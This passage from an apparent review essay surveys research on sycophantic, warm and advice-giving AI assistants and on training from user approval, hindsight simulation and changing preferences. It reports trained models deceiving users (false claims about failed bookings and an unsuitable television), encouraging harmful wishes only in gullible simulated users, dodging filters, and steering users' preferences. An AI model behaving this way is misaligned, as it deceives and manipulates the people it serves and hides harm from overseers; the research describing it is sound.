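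The study also had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. It compared only replies that took the user's side with replies that disapproved, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. Most developers trying to reduce flattery would want replies somewhere between siding with the user and disapproving.

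*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five later experiments, with 3,075 people, that include the missing comparisons. In one, participants named someone close to them whom they would normally ask for advice, discussed their problem with either a flattering or a neutral AI, and then said how they expected a conversation with that person to go. Another randomly assigned people to a flattering AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI, and followed them over time. The paper concludes that after people use flattering AI, dealing with other people comes to feel harder and less rewarding.

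If that holds up, it is another harm that would not be visible in users' ratings of the assistant. The user who keeps asking for reassurance might rate every reply highly and gradually find her friends tiring by comparison. However, the long experiment measured attitudes towards relationships, and people who find their friends more tiring may still see them just as often.

### Advice that people follow

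AI advice does well when people judge it by reading it. *When AI Gives Advice* reports two studies, with 210 participants in total, in which experts compared advice from language models with the top-voted answers on Reddit. The experts ranked the models' advice higher overall, and also for effectiveness, warmth and how willing they would be to seek such advice again. This is a favourable result, since the top-voted answers had already beaten many others, but nobody in the comparison had to live with the consequences of the advice.

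In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people to represent the UK population. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter with GPT-4o, about health, work or relationships. A control group talked to the same model about hobbies and interests. Both groups answered questions about their mood and wellbeing before the conversation, right after it, and two to three weeks later, when about 95% were still taking part.

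At follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal matter said they had taken the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, where the model also made suggestions. People didn't become more cautious when more was at stake. Even among those who had called their problem very serious, 62% reported following the advice.

Right after the conversation, the personal-advice group scored slightly lower (0.09) on wellbeing than the hobby group, on a scale that combined several questionnaires. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero, and both groups were roughly back to where they started. Giving the model background information about the person raised advice-taking from 73.6% to 77.7% and wellbeing at follow-up by 0.05, but these participants still did no better than those who had chatted about hobbies.

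In the follow-up, the researchers also asked people to rate, in hindsight, whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. The difference was the same among people who had been given suggestions about a hobby. Perhaps acting on almost any suggestion is good for people, or perhaps people who act on suggestions were about to feel better anyway. Without the hobby group as a control, the ratings would have looked like evidence that AI advice about personal problems works.

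The result doesn't show that the advice was useless. The control group also spent 20 minutes with a friendly chatbot, so the trial can't compare AI advice with no AI or with advice from a friend. Someone who books a medical appointment they had put off may benefit without feeling any different three weeks later. Most of the participants' problems were minor, and each person had only one conversation.

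The trial did not find harm either. About 6 to 8% of people in each group got noticeably worse on short measures of depression or anxiety, regardless of what they had talked about. The researchers' system blocked harmful messages before anyone saw them, but only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful.

### A month with a warmer assistant

A single conversation can't show whether people get tired of an assistant or attached to it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a model behaved as if it wanted to befriend its users and tracked the results for four weeks. This behaviour, which they call relationship-seeking, includes jokes, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, and signs of personal interest in the user.

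The researchers controlled the model's warmth with a *steering vector*, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. Adding the vector to Llama-3.1-70B made it warmer, and subtracting it made it colder and more formal. The researchers made five versions of the model by varying the vector's multiplier from −1 to +1. Users can't undo this effect through conversation, as they might with a written instruction.

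The main trial had 2,028 British adults, who talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday. It also randomized whether they discussed personal and emotional topics or UK politics, and whether the model could remember earlier chats. Another 1,506 people talked to a model once and answered questions a month later.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points, partly because people tired of the warm versions and slightly more because they grew to like the cold ones. They never found the warm versions more helpful. A developer that collected ratings only from first conversations would therefore measure an engagement advantage for warmth nearly three times as large as the one a month later.

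Attachment, by contrast, grew more with warm models. People with warm models reported more sadness when conversations ended than people with cold models did, by an average of 6 points over the month, and their sadness grew faster. They also became keener to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points. Much of the growth in sadness came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access, so some of it may have been a response to the study ending.

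The researchers describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", a pattern known from research on addiction. They classified 23% of participants as wanting the model more while liking it less. Some may have been classified this way by chance, because individual trends over 20 sessions are noisy. The comparison between randomised groups is more reliable. For every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When people also discussed emotional topics, there was one more for every 11. The largest group, 45%, came to both like and want the model more, which could happen equally with a useful tool or a pleasant habit.

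Warm models also lifted people's mood slightly more during each conversation, by 2.5 points, though this advantage faded. On a hedonist view of wellbeing, it was still a benefit while it lasted. After four weeks, questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing showed no difference between users of the warm and cold versions. The margin of error was ±0.05 standard deviations, so even a modest effect of 0.1 standard deviations would have shown up. A combined measure of loneliness and social connection showed no clear difference either.

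People who discussed emotional topics for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had talked to a model only once, the emotional group was no worse off and the politics group was somewhat better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that emotional conversations take up time that could have gone to something more beneficial. The comparison with people who talked to a model once is weaker, because people weren't randomly assigned to one conversation or a month of them.

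Liking and attachment both peaked at a moderate dose of warmth, a multiplier of 0.5, and fell at the highest dose. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28. The trial used one fairly small model and ordinary adults on a fixed schedule, so we can't tell from it what happens to someone who talks to an AI companion for hours every night.

### Longer use and loneliness

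Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, cite several earlier studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness, even over short periods. These findings needn't conflict with the four-week results, because a conversation can make someone feel less alone that evening without changing how lonely they are a month later.

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Loneliness fell slightly over the month, but so did the time people spent socialising. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so something else, such as the holidays, could have caused either change.

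After adjusting for time spent, people who used either voice version of the chatbot ended up slightly less lonely than people who used text, by 0.03 to 0.04 on a four-point scale. They were also less emotionally dependent on it, by 0.07 for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the expressive one on a five-point scale. The expressive voice was associated with the least dependence and was also used the most, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text.

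These differences are tiny, and adjusting for time makes them harder to interpret. The voices made people talk for longer, so the adjusted results compare voice users with text users who talked for the same time, and the two groups may be different kinds of people. The advantages of voice also shrank or disappeared among people who used the chatbot most.

People in the trial who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less, were more dependent on the chatbot and reported more compulsive use. The analysis accounted for how lonely, sociable or dependent each person was at the start. But these are still correlations, because the trial did not assign people to use the chatbot more or less.

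An invented example shows why adjusting for initial loneliness isn't enough to isolate the chatbot's effect. A hundred people start the month equally lonely, with a score of 2 out of 4. In the second week, ten of them go through a break-up. They start talking to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day instead of five, and their loneliness rises to 3. The other 90 stay at 2. An analyst will find that heavier users ended the month lonelier, even after adjusting for starting scores. Yet the chatbot may have had no effect, or may even have helped, if those ten people would have reached 3.4 without it.

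The same problem affects any survey that links wellbeing to how much people confide in an AI companion. People may confide a great deal because something has gone wrong. The trial by Kirk and colleagues avoids part of this problem because it assigned conversation topics at random. People assigned emotional topics became more comfortable disclosing personal information, by nearly 7 points out of 100, and had slightly worse emotional health than the politics group. This shows the effect of assigning the topic, but it doesn't separate the effect of confiding from the effect of thinking about one's troubles every weekday for a month.

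If heavy users are lonelier, they are a sensible group for a developer to check on, whatever the cause. The correlation is also a reason not to use minutes per day as a sign that people are doing well. But the developer can't use it to predict the effect of capping daily use. In the invented example, a cap would take away the ten people's company in the worst fortnight of their year. To learn whether a cap helps, the developer would have to try it on a random half of its users.

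### Better with help, worse without it

Skills are easier to test than wellbeing, because people can try the task again without the assistant. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks including mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI help, but without it they did significantly worse than the comparison group and were more likely to give up.

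This is the clearest case here of an immediate benefit followed by later harm, and the harm is a measured outcome rather than an opinion or an intention. It is also relevant to the student who is delighted with finished code. She has good reason to approve, because the code works and she has it sooner. Liu suggests that the assistance teaches people to expect immediate answers, so they lose the experience of working through something difficult.

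Lower persistence matters most when the user wants to learn. For someone who needs one table translated for a meeting, doing the next one badly without help may not matter. The result applies to assistants that give complete answers, and a tutor that gave hints might have a different effect. It would also take a much longer trial to show that people lose a skill over a year of work, rather than just do worse on test questions in an experiment.

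### Approval, intentions and outcomes side by side

The table separates what people thought of the assistant, what they meant to do, and what researchers later measured or asked them to report. Most differences in approval are clear, but several differences in wellbeing are close to zero.

| Kind of effect | Comparison | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Flagged conversations and all rated ones | Larger share of thumbs-up for flagged ones | *Who's in Charge?* |
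| Approval | Affirming and disapproving replies | Affirming replies rated 9 to 15% higher in quality | Cheng and colleagues |
| Approval | Warm and cold models | Warm ones 11 points more engaging at first, 4 by the twentieth session | Kirk and colleagues |
| Approval in hindsight | Personal advice and hobby chat | No difference in how far the advice made people feel better | Luettgau and colleagues |
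| Intentions | Affirming and disapproving replies | Less willingness to make amends, more willingness to return | Cheng and colleagues |
| Intentions | Warm and cold models, four weeks | About 6 points more interest in future AI companionship | Kirk and colleagues |
| Outcome: reported attitude | Flattering AI over time | Human interaction feels more effortful and less satisfying | *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* |
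| Outcome: reported behaviour | Personal advice and hobby chat | 75.6% and 59.5% said they followed the advice | Luettgau and colleagues |
| Outcome: wellbeing | Personal advice and hobby chat, two to three weeks | No clear difference | Luettgau and colleagues |
| Outcome: wellbeing | Warm and cold models, four weeks | No clear difference | Kirk and colleagues |
| Outcome: loneliness and dependence | Voice and text, adjusted for time spent | Slightly lower with voice, but not among heavy users | Fang and colleagues |
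| Outcome: unaided performance | People who had AI help and people who didn't | Worse results and more giving up after AI help | Liu |

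## Training on immediate approval and training on later judgement

Developers can use ratings to measure how much people like an existing assistant, or they can train on the ratings, which changes the assistant so that it scores higher. A bias in the ratings that does little damage when they are used for measurement can do a great deal when they are used for training.

### Why optimising a rating differs from reading it

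Suppose a rating is the sum of how much a reply helps and how much it flatters. Among the assistant's ordinary replies, helpfulness and flattery vary independently, each with a standard deviation of one point. The ratings alone then give a developer a fair guide to helpfulness, because a reply rated two points above average will typically be one point more helpful than average.

Now suppose the assistant writes 16 replies to every message and the user gets the one with the highest rating. On average, that reply scores 2.5 points above an ordinary one, with 1.25 points coming from help and 1.25 from flattery. Users are still better off than before, but by only half the increase in ratings, and the assistant now flatters them in every conversation.

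The outcome is worse when an assistant can make a reply more flattering by making it less helpful, for instance by calling a flawed plan sound. Early in training, an assistant can raise its ratings by following instructions and making fewer mistakes. Once it has made those improvements, misleading people may be the main way left to score higher, and more training then raises the ratings while making the replies less useful. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once someone optimises for it.

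In 2023, Sharma and colleagues checked whether the human comparisons used in training favored answers that agreed with the user. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a model to predict the human choice from these features. It was right about 71% of the time on new pairs, roughly matching a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

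An edge of that size is easy to overlook, but reinforcement learning can collect it on every reply.

As Sharma and colleagues optimised answers harder against the preference model behind Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. When they gave the preference model a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers, it selected more truthful answers than it normally did. It could therefore identify truthful answers better than its usual scores showed.

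### Training on simulated users' thumbs

Paid raters usually judge other people's conversations, and the assistant knows nothing about the raters. When users rate their own conversations, those conversations contain clues about what will please them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what an assistant does with those clues. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each batch of conversations, they trained the assistant to make replies like those rated thumbs-up more likely and those rated thumbs-down less likely. The updated assistant then held the next batch.

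| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking a drug | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | Having tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
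| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. The harmful behaviour still appeared within a few cycles, even though training could reinforce it only if the assistant happened to write a harmful reply. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad replies, which is unrealistic for therapy-like talk. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy-talk training with only 2% of users rewarding bad replies. Each user's short background suggested that these 2% were gullible or overdependent and that the others were independent. The assistant learned to encourage harmful wishes in the 2% and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the backgrounds didn't explicitly describe a user as gullible.

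This kind of harm is easy to miss in averages. If an assistant treats 98% of users properly, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little after training, even when every user had rewarded bad replies. When only 2% of users had done so, the assistant's scores were no different from the original model's.

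The main limitation is that no real people took part. The researchers chose the 2% figure and wrote the instructions that made those simulated users reward harmful replies. They also call the setting about trying something harmful unrealistic, because the user who tried it always had a good time. The experiments show what training does if a small minority of users rewards harmful replies, but not whether 2% of real users do.

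### What the mitigations achieved

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. The harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data. But scores on the public tests improved, so the assistant looked safer than it was.

They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of written principles and a five-point scale of harm, and in one version they used the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. The vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the vetoes stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned instead to talk people out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. This is harder to detect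 than a false claim about a booking.

The vetoes removed most of the openly harmful conversations about therapy and politics. The remaining ones were borderline cases that the filter had classified as harmless, and the assistant could still learn harmful behaviour from them.

Reading the assistant's reasoning also offered little protection. When Williams and colleagues gave a trained model a private scratchpad, it nearly always justified encouraging a harmful wish as good for the user. This should worry developers who train for long-term wellbeing, because an appeal to the user's wellbeing is exactly the reasoning they would hope to see.

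Other work makes the basic risk more credible, but none of it shows a deployed assistant singling out vulnerable users. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators about whether answers to factual and programming questions were correct. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update showed that real users can favour a sycophantic assistant in an A/B test. But the preference model tested in *Who's in Charge?* didn't make disempowering answers more common, perhaps because it had also learned to favour honesty and harmlessness.

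### Hindsight simulation

Some of these failures depend on when the user gives the rating. A traveller who wrongly believes she has a ticket may give a thumbs-up today and want to withdraw the rating at the airport.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, proposes simulating the consequences and collecting the judgement afterwards, so that nobody has to wait for the consequences or suffer them. The method relies on distinguishing what users expect from what they get.

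A user's *utility* is how well things go after the conversation:

U = Σ γ^t · r(s_t, a_t)

The sum covers the end of the conversation and the N steps after it. At each step t, s_t is the state of the world, a_t is what the user does, and r is how good the result is by the user's own preferences. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight.

Nobody knows U when the conversation ends, so someone has to estimate it. The two estimates differ in where they get the facts:

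foresight value = expected U, taking the facts from the user's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = expected U, taking the facts from a separate model of the world

The conversation influences what the user does next in both estimates, but in the foresight value it also influences how well the user expects that choice to turn out. An assistant can therefore raise the foresight value by being useful or by making the user more optimistic. If the world model ignores the assistant's claims, optimism raises the hindsight value only when it leads to a better choice. The world model may be mistaken, but the assistant gains nothing by describing facts too favourably when the model gets them from elsewhere.

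### The television, step by step

In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer needs an 8K television and wants the cheapest one. The assistant can see which televisions meet these requirements, but the customer can't.

| Television | Price | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified |
| C | $1,438 | 8K |

An assistant trained on immediate feedback correctly says that A and C have 8K. It then recommends B, claiming that B also has 8K, and the customer buys B. An assistant trained with hindsight recommends C, and the customer buys C.

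Liang and colleagues score a purchase as −1 if the item lacks the required feature. If the item has the feature, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price the customer paid. Buying nothing scores 0. C scores 1438/1438, or 1, and A would score 1438/1860, or 0.77. B scores −1 if we count an unspecified resolution as a missing one.

But the customer who has just heard about B also expects a score of 1, with $428 left over. If someone asks then which conversation was better, the customer has good reason to pick the one with the lie.

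To produce training data, the researchers had a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, play the customer. It consulted the assistants of two shops and decided what to buy from each. In the ordinary condition, it then picked the shop that had served it better. In the hindsight condition, it picked after seeing whether its purchases met the requirement. Training was otherwise the same, with 10,000 comparisons for each type of task.

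When trained on immediate feedback, one version of the assistant reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average utility fell to −0.71. The scoring rule implies that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable. With training on hindsight feedback, average utility was 0.18. It was still 0.12 when the assistant's own smaller model simulated the outcomes, so the method didn't depend on a much stronger simulator.

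### What 200 shoppers thought before and after

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 Americans to shop with the trained assistants, half with each kind. Each participant received a requirement, asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

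| Measure | RLHF, immediate feedback | RLHS, simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

An A/B test based on immediate ratings would have found no meaningful difference between the two assistants, but the RLHF assistant's customers would have been better off, on average, buying nothing. Their immediate ratings also had no detectable correlation with their utility, whereas the ratings from the other assistant's customers were correlated with theirs. Training on immediate ratings seems to have made those ratings a much worse guide to utility.

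These participants followed a requirement the researchers had assigned rather than spending their own money, and they learned the outcome within a session of about five minutes. The study is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters when an assistant can gain from lying and the user soon learns the truth. It gives little indication of how large the benefit would be when outcomes are slower and less certain.

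Hindsight also helps only with what the customer eventually finds out. Another simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained assistant said that the $950 one was the only suitable option. The customer bought it, learned that it had adjustable racks, and had no reason to complain, although the purchase scores only 770/950, or 0.81. Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information, but the assistant's statement was false. A fuller version of the simulation, which they call *oracle hindsight*, should prevent this by giving the customer all the relevant information about the outcome, but real customers seldom get that much.

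### From a shop to personal advice

One step of hindsight was enough to judge the television. Many personal decisions take much longer to play out, and Liang and colleagues provide a formula for how much a judgement can miss by stopping early. If R is the gap between the best and worst possible reward in one step, then stopping after N steps can misstate the difference between two assistants by at most:

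γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ)

Suppose each step is a week and R is 1. With γ at 0.9, a week one year from now counts for less than 1% as much as this week, and after 20 weeks of hindsight, at most 1.1 of a possible 10 points remain unsettled. With γ at 0.99, a week one year from now counts for about 60% as much as this week, and after 50 weeks of hindsight, up to 60 of a possible 100 points remain unsettled. A γ of 0.99 seems closer to how people should think about leaving a marriage or a career.

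The simulator also needs the facts. In the shop, it can look them up in a table that the assistant can't alter. There is no such table for the user who keeps asking for reassurance, and almost all the information available about the other person comes from the conversation. Liang and colleagues suggest keeping the simulator independent by leaving the conversation out of its prompt, but without the details about late replies and cancelled dinners, it can't predict how things will go with this person.

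A developer might let the simulator read the user's account anyway, and it would then fill the gaps with typical stories. It might make the other person uninterested in 80% of such cases when the true figure is 50%. On the invented mood scores from earlier, comfort scores +8 if the other person is interested and −16 if not, while candour scores −8 either way. Comfort would then average −11.2 in the simulation, so the assistant would learn to be candid. In reality comfort would average −4, so candour would leave users 4 points worse off on average. Simulating more outcomes with the same 80% figure would reinforce the error.

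The preferences are uncertain as well. The television customer had one absolute requirement and preferred low prices, so everyone could agree on what counted as a good purchase. For personal advice, a developer first has to choose among accounts of wellbeing, and the judgements produced by simulated hindsight will depend on that choice.

The method should carry over best to the parts of advice that someone can check. It could discourage an assistant from telling a tenant that she will certainly recover her deposit, or a student that a course leads to a certificate when it doesn't. Liang and colleagues got similar results in a simulation of course advising. The training may also make a model more honest on other tasks. Training with hindsight only in the shop raised a model's average accuracy on tests for fabricated claims from 44% to 50%, while accuracy after ordinary RLHF was 43%. The improvement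 on a test of sycophancy was much smaller.

For the rest, a simulation could still help raters by showing them several possible endings, rather than treating one simulated future as the truth. A rater will probably judge a comforting reply more carefully after reading one ending in which the other person was just busy and another in which the user waited eight weeks for nothing.

### Working out which reply was responsible

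A developer can wait for the real outcome instead of simulating it, but must then work out which replies produced it. Researchers call this the *credit-assignment problem*.

Suppose the user who wants reassurance receives 40 replies over ten weeks and then says she regrets the time she lost. Her regret may have been caused by one reply in the third week, by all the replies together, or by a friend's remark. The simplest training method would make all 40 replies less likely, including the ones that helped. With enough users, these errors average out, because helpful replies also appear in conversations that end well. But the developer gets at most one late answer from each user instead of a possible 40 immediate ratings, and most users may not answer at all.

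Anderson and colleagues warn that training tends to follow whatever signal is plentiful, and they suggest several ways to make more use of later outcomes. The first in the table takes the fewest resources and the last takes the most. The last two need answers to follow-up questions.

| Route | What the developer pays for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Markers in each reply | A checklist and a model or person to apply it | The markers may not predict how users fare |
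| Follow-up questions | Contact with consenting users days or weeks later | Few answers, and none points to a particular reply |
| A model that predicts how a conversation will turn out | Many finished conversations with known outcomes | The assistant may learn to please the predictor |
| Comparison of whole conversations | Outcomes for many long conversations | Users' circumstances differ as well as the replies |

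Markers are features of a reply that psychologists have linked to wellbeing. A rater might check whether the reply helps the user live with uncertainty, invites them to consider someone else's point of view, and offers support without endorsing a doubtful claim. This avoids the credit problem because raters don't need to measure outcomes, but researchers would first have to show that the markers affect those outcomes. The assistant could also learn to use the markers without helping the user, for example by answering a question about a train timetable with a question about how the other person might see things.

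Follow-up questions provide the missing outcomes. Anderson and colleagues would use the answers for evaluation first, and would train on them only where researchers have shown that they are valid. That order makes sense because training on a flawed reward builds the error into the assistant, which is worse than misleading the developer once in an evaluation.

A predictive model gives each reply a share of the credit or blame for a later outcome. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that the user will later be glad of the conversation. After another comforting reply, the estimate falls to 55%, so that reply gets a penalty of 5 points. The next reply asks a question that leads the user to count the cancelled dinners. The estimate rises to 65%, so that reply gets a bonus of 10 points.

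These bonuses are fairly safe if the developer adds them to a reward for the real outcome. Over a conversation, they add up to the last estimate minus the first. If the developer sets the last estimate to zero once the real outcome arrives, the total depends only on where the conversation started, so the bonuses can't change which behaviour scores best. But if the developer drops the real outcome to save money and rewards only the estimates, the assistant could score well by writing conversations that only look likely to end well, which brings back the original problem.

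A developer can avoid dividing credit among individual replies by comparing whole conversations and preferring those that ended in clarity to those that ended in regret. In ordinary RLHF, raters compare two answers to the same message. But two ten-week conversations share very little, and one may have ended without regret only because the user's partner was more interested. Randomly assigning users to different versions of the assistant removes this bias on average, but requires many more conversations.

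### When the assistant changes the judge

All the methods based on later judgement depend on asking users how things went, and by then the assistant may have been influencing them for weeks.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If the assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health may be easier than continuing to encourage her. Alice would then eat what she likes without guilt, be truly satisfied, and give the assistant an excellent rating in hindsight.

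Reinforcement learning usually assumes one fixed reward function, so its standard mathematics can't represent a person whose judgement changes. Carroll and colleagues write the reward as R_θ, where θ stands for everything about a person that affects their judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action by the assistant can change θ as well as the world. The person can then score the same event differently before and after the change, so a developer who wants the assistant to maximise reward has to specify which θ to use.

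Their simplest example is Bob, whose feed can show him conspiracy theories. At first, he rates being shown one at −100. The first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later exposure at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as they occur, the total is −100, then 0, then +100. Converting him is therefore the best policy whenever the system plans more than two steps ahead.

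If the system relies only on the later Bob's judgement, even the first step of converting him is rewarded, because he also approves of that exposure in hindsight. Using later judgement, which protected the television customer, therefore creates a stronger incentive to manipulate Bob. Hindsight simulation doesn't address this, since Liang and colleagues treat the customer's preferences as fixed. That assumption is reasonable for someone buying a television, but much less so for someone who talks to an assistant every night.

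Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't reliably help. Clickbait gets a good reaction now but makes people trust the feed less later, so a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it. With Bob, the short-sighted system does better because it leaves him alone. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of simple cases, if people give higher average rewards after the assistant has changed them, changing them becomes the best policy once the system plans far enough ahead.

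For language models, the long-term version of this was still mostly theoretical in 2024. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten exchanges, but the training was too unstable to produce clearly more harm than training over one or two. They expect manipulation to become more effective as the methods improve.

### Which self should judge

The writer who asked for blunt criticism might stop wanting it after a year of gentle replies. Several different judges could assess the replies she gets.

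| Judge | In the writer's case | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Her earlier self | Wants blunt criticism | Can't take account of anything she learns later |
| Her self at each moment | Dislikes the criticism, then enjoys the gentleness | The assistant may profit from changing her early |
| Her later self | Is glad of the gentle replies | May approve because of what the assistant did to her |
| Her self without the assistant | Wants whatever she would have come to want anyway | Nobody can observe her, and she may miss changes for the better |
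| Her informed self | Knows what each kind of feedback does to her writing | Someone has to decide what she would want |
| All her possible selves | Must each prefer the assistant to no assistant | They may agree only on doing nothing |

The writer's earlier self seems the safest one to serve, because the assistant can't change what she wanted in the past, but what she wanted may have been a mistake. If she finds that harsh notes stop her working, an assistant loyal to her earlier self would keep being harsh, and might try to argue her out of what she had learned. Serving the earlier self can also produce a later one who hates the result. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. The assistant makes him one, and he then dislikes every day of it.

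A user has the most experience later, including of things nobody could have explained to her in advance. She is then the right judge of whether she should have cut forty pages from her book, as long as the assistant hasn't changed what she values in a book. But her approval doesn't show whether she learned something or just got used to being praised.

An informed self might be able to tell these apart, since she would know how the gentle replies had affected her. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with using an informed self as the judge if the developer picks the right one, but the developer has to guess what she would want, as with Lonnie-Plus.

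The last row of the table is their own proposal. An assistant passes if every possible version of the person would rate its behaviour at least as highly as having no assistant. If someone wants a bug fixed, probably no version of them would object. In Bob's case, the assistant passes only if it does nothing. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definitive answer exists, but they point out that people generally help one another acceptably without such a theory.

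Kanwal and Tran take the later self as the judge but limit what she can authorise. Their *reflective-endorsement constraint* is:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened, θ_T is the person's state at the end, and D is how dissatisfied that person is when looking back. D is high if she thinks some readily available alternative would have been better, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the developer will accept. Because D is limited rather than used as a reward, the assistant gains nothing by making her more delighted once D is within the limit. But an assistant can easily stay within the limit if it has changed her enough to remove all regret.

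Kanwal and Tran therefore limit the assistant's influence on a person's preferences, measured against those she would have had under some baseline, such as very little intervention or, for a student, a human tutor. Their limit adds up the distance from the baseline at every step, so a student's lasting love of mathematics would count further towards the limit each month, even if her preferences stopped changing. A limit on new change in each period would fit their purpose better. The proposal is a sketch with no experiments, and it leaves the developer to choose the baseline and the amount of permitted influence.

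They also require that the assistant not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This can cover harm that users don't regret. In the Claude.ai study, users who had apparently adopted a false belief gave more thumbs-up than average, so their ratings showed no sign of regret. A developer that waited for complaints would have missed most of the harm, but it could have checked some of the beliefs against evidence. The same check wouldn't help the writer, because she can lose her taste for criticism without believing anything false.

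## When an assistant may go against what a user wants now

Even a developer with perfect measurements would meet users who want something tonight that will leave them worse off. Withholding it may be *paternalism*, which means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. The case for departing from a user's present wish has four premises:

1. The user wants X now.
2. X is worse for them than some alternative, by their own standards.
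3. The assistant can tell.
4. Departing from X respects them more than giving it to them.

The last premise is the hardest to establish. You may know that a friend will regret a third drink, and the friend may agree in the morning, but that doesn't entitle you to pour the drink out.

### Three requests

A cook who is clearly hoping for praise asks an assistant what it thinks of his plan for a lunch café. The plan assumes 150 lunches a day, but the kitchen can produce only 60. A student has decided to leave her boyfriend and wants the assistant to write the breakup message. A retired bus driver who lives alone talks to an assistant for two hours every evening and says the conversations help.

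The student and the driver have said what they want, but the cook has only asked for an opinion. If he wants praise because he would take it as evidence that the plan is good, then unfounded praise doesn't give him what he wants, and an assistant that withholds it isn't overriding his wishes.

**Whether it is worse for them.** The cook wants a café that pays its rent, so false praise is almost certainly worse for him. A script could be better or worse for the student. Some Claude users regretted sending messages the assistant had drafted, and *Who's in Charge?* describes others who asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and received exact wording, emojis and instructions such as to wait three to four hours. A script is worse for the student if she wants to end things in her own words, but she may be glad of it for years if she freezes whenever she tries to write, or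 is afraid of him.

The driver knows best how his evenings feel. In TechRadar's *'I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits'*, people describe valuing a chatbot's support while knowing it was unreliable. One had to revise for an exam three weeks after her father died, and says Claude gave her the right mix of grief counselling and exam preparation. But everyone in the article who had relied heavily on AI in a difficult period later found its validation hollow. For one woman, this happened when the chatbot mistakenly took her boss's side in a conversation she had pasted in. These are a journalist's interviews with a handful of people, and support that later felt hollow may still have been good for someone at the time, so the second premise is unproven for the driver.

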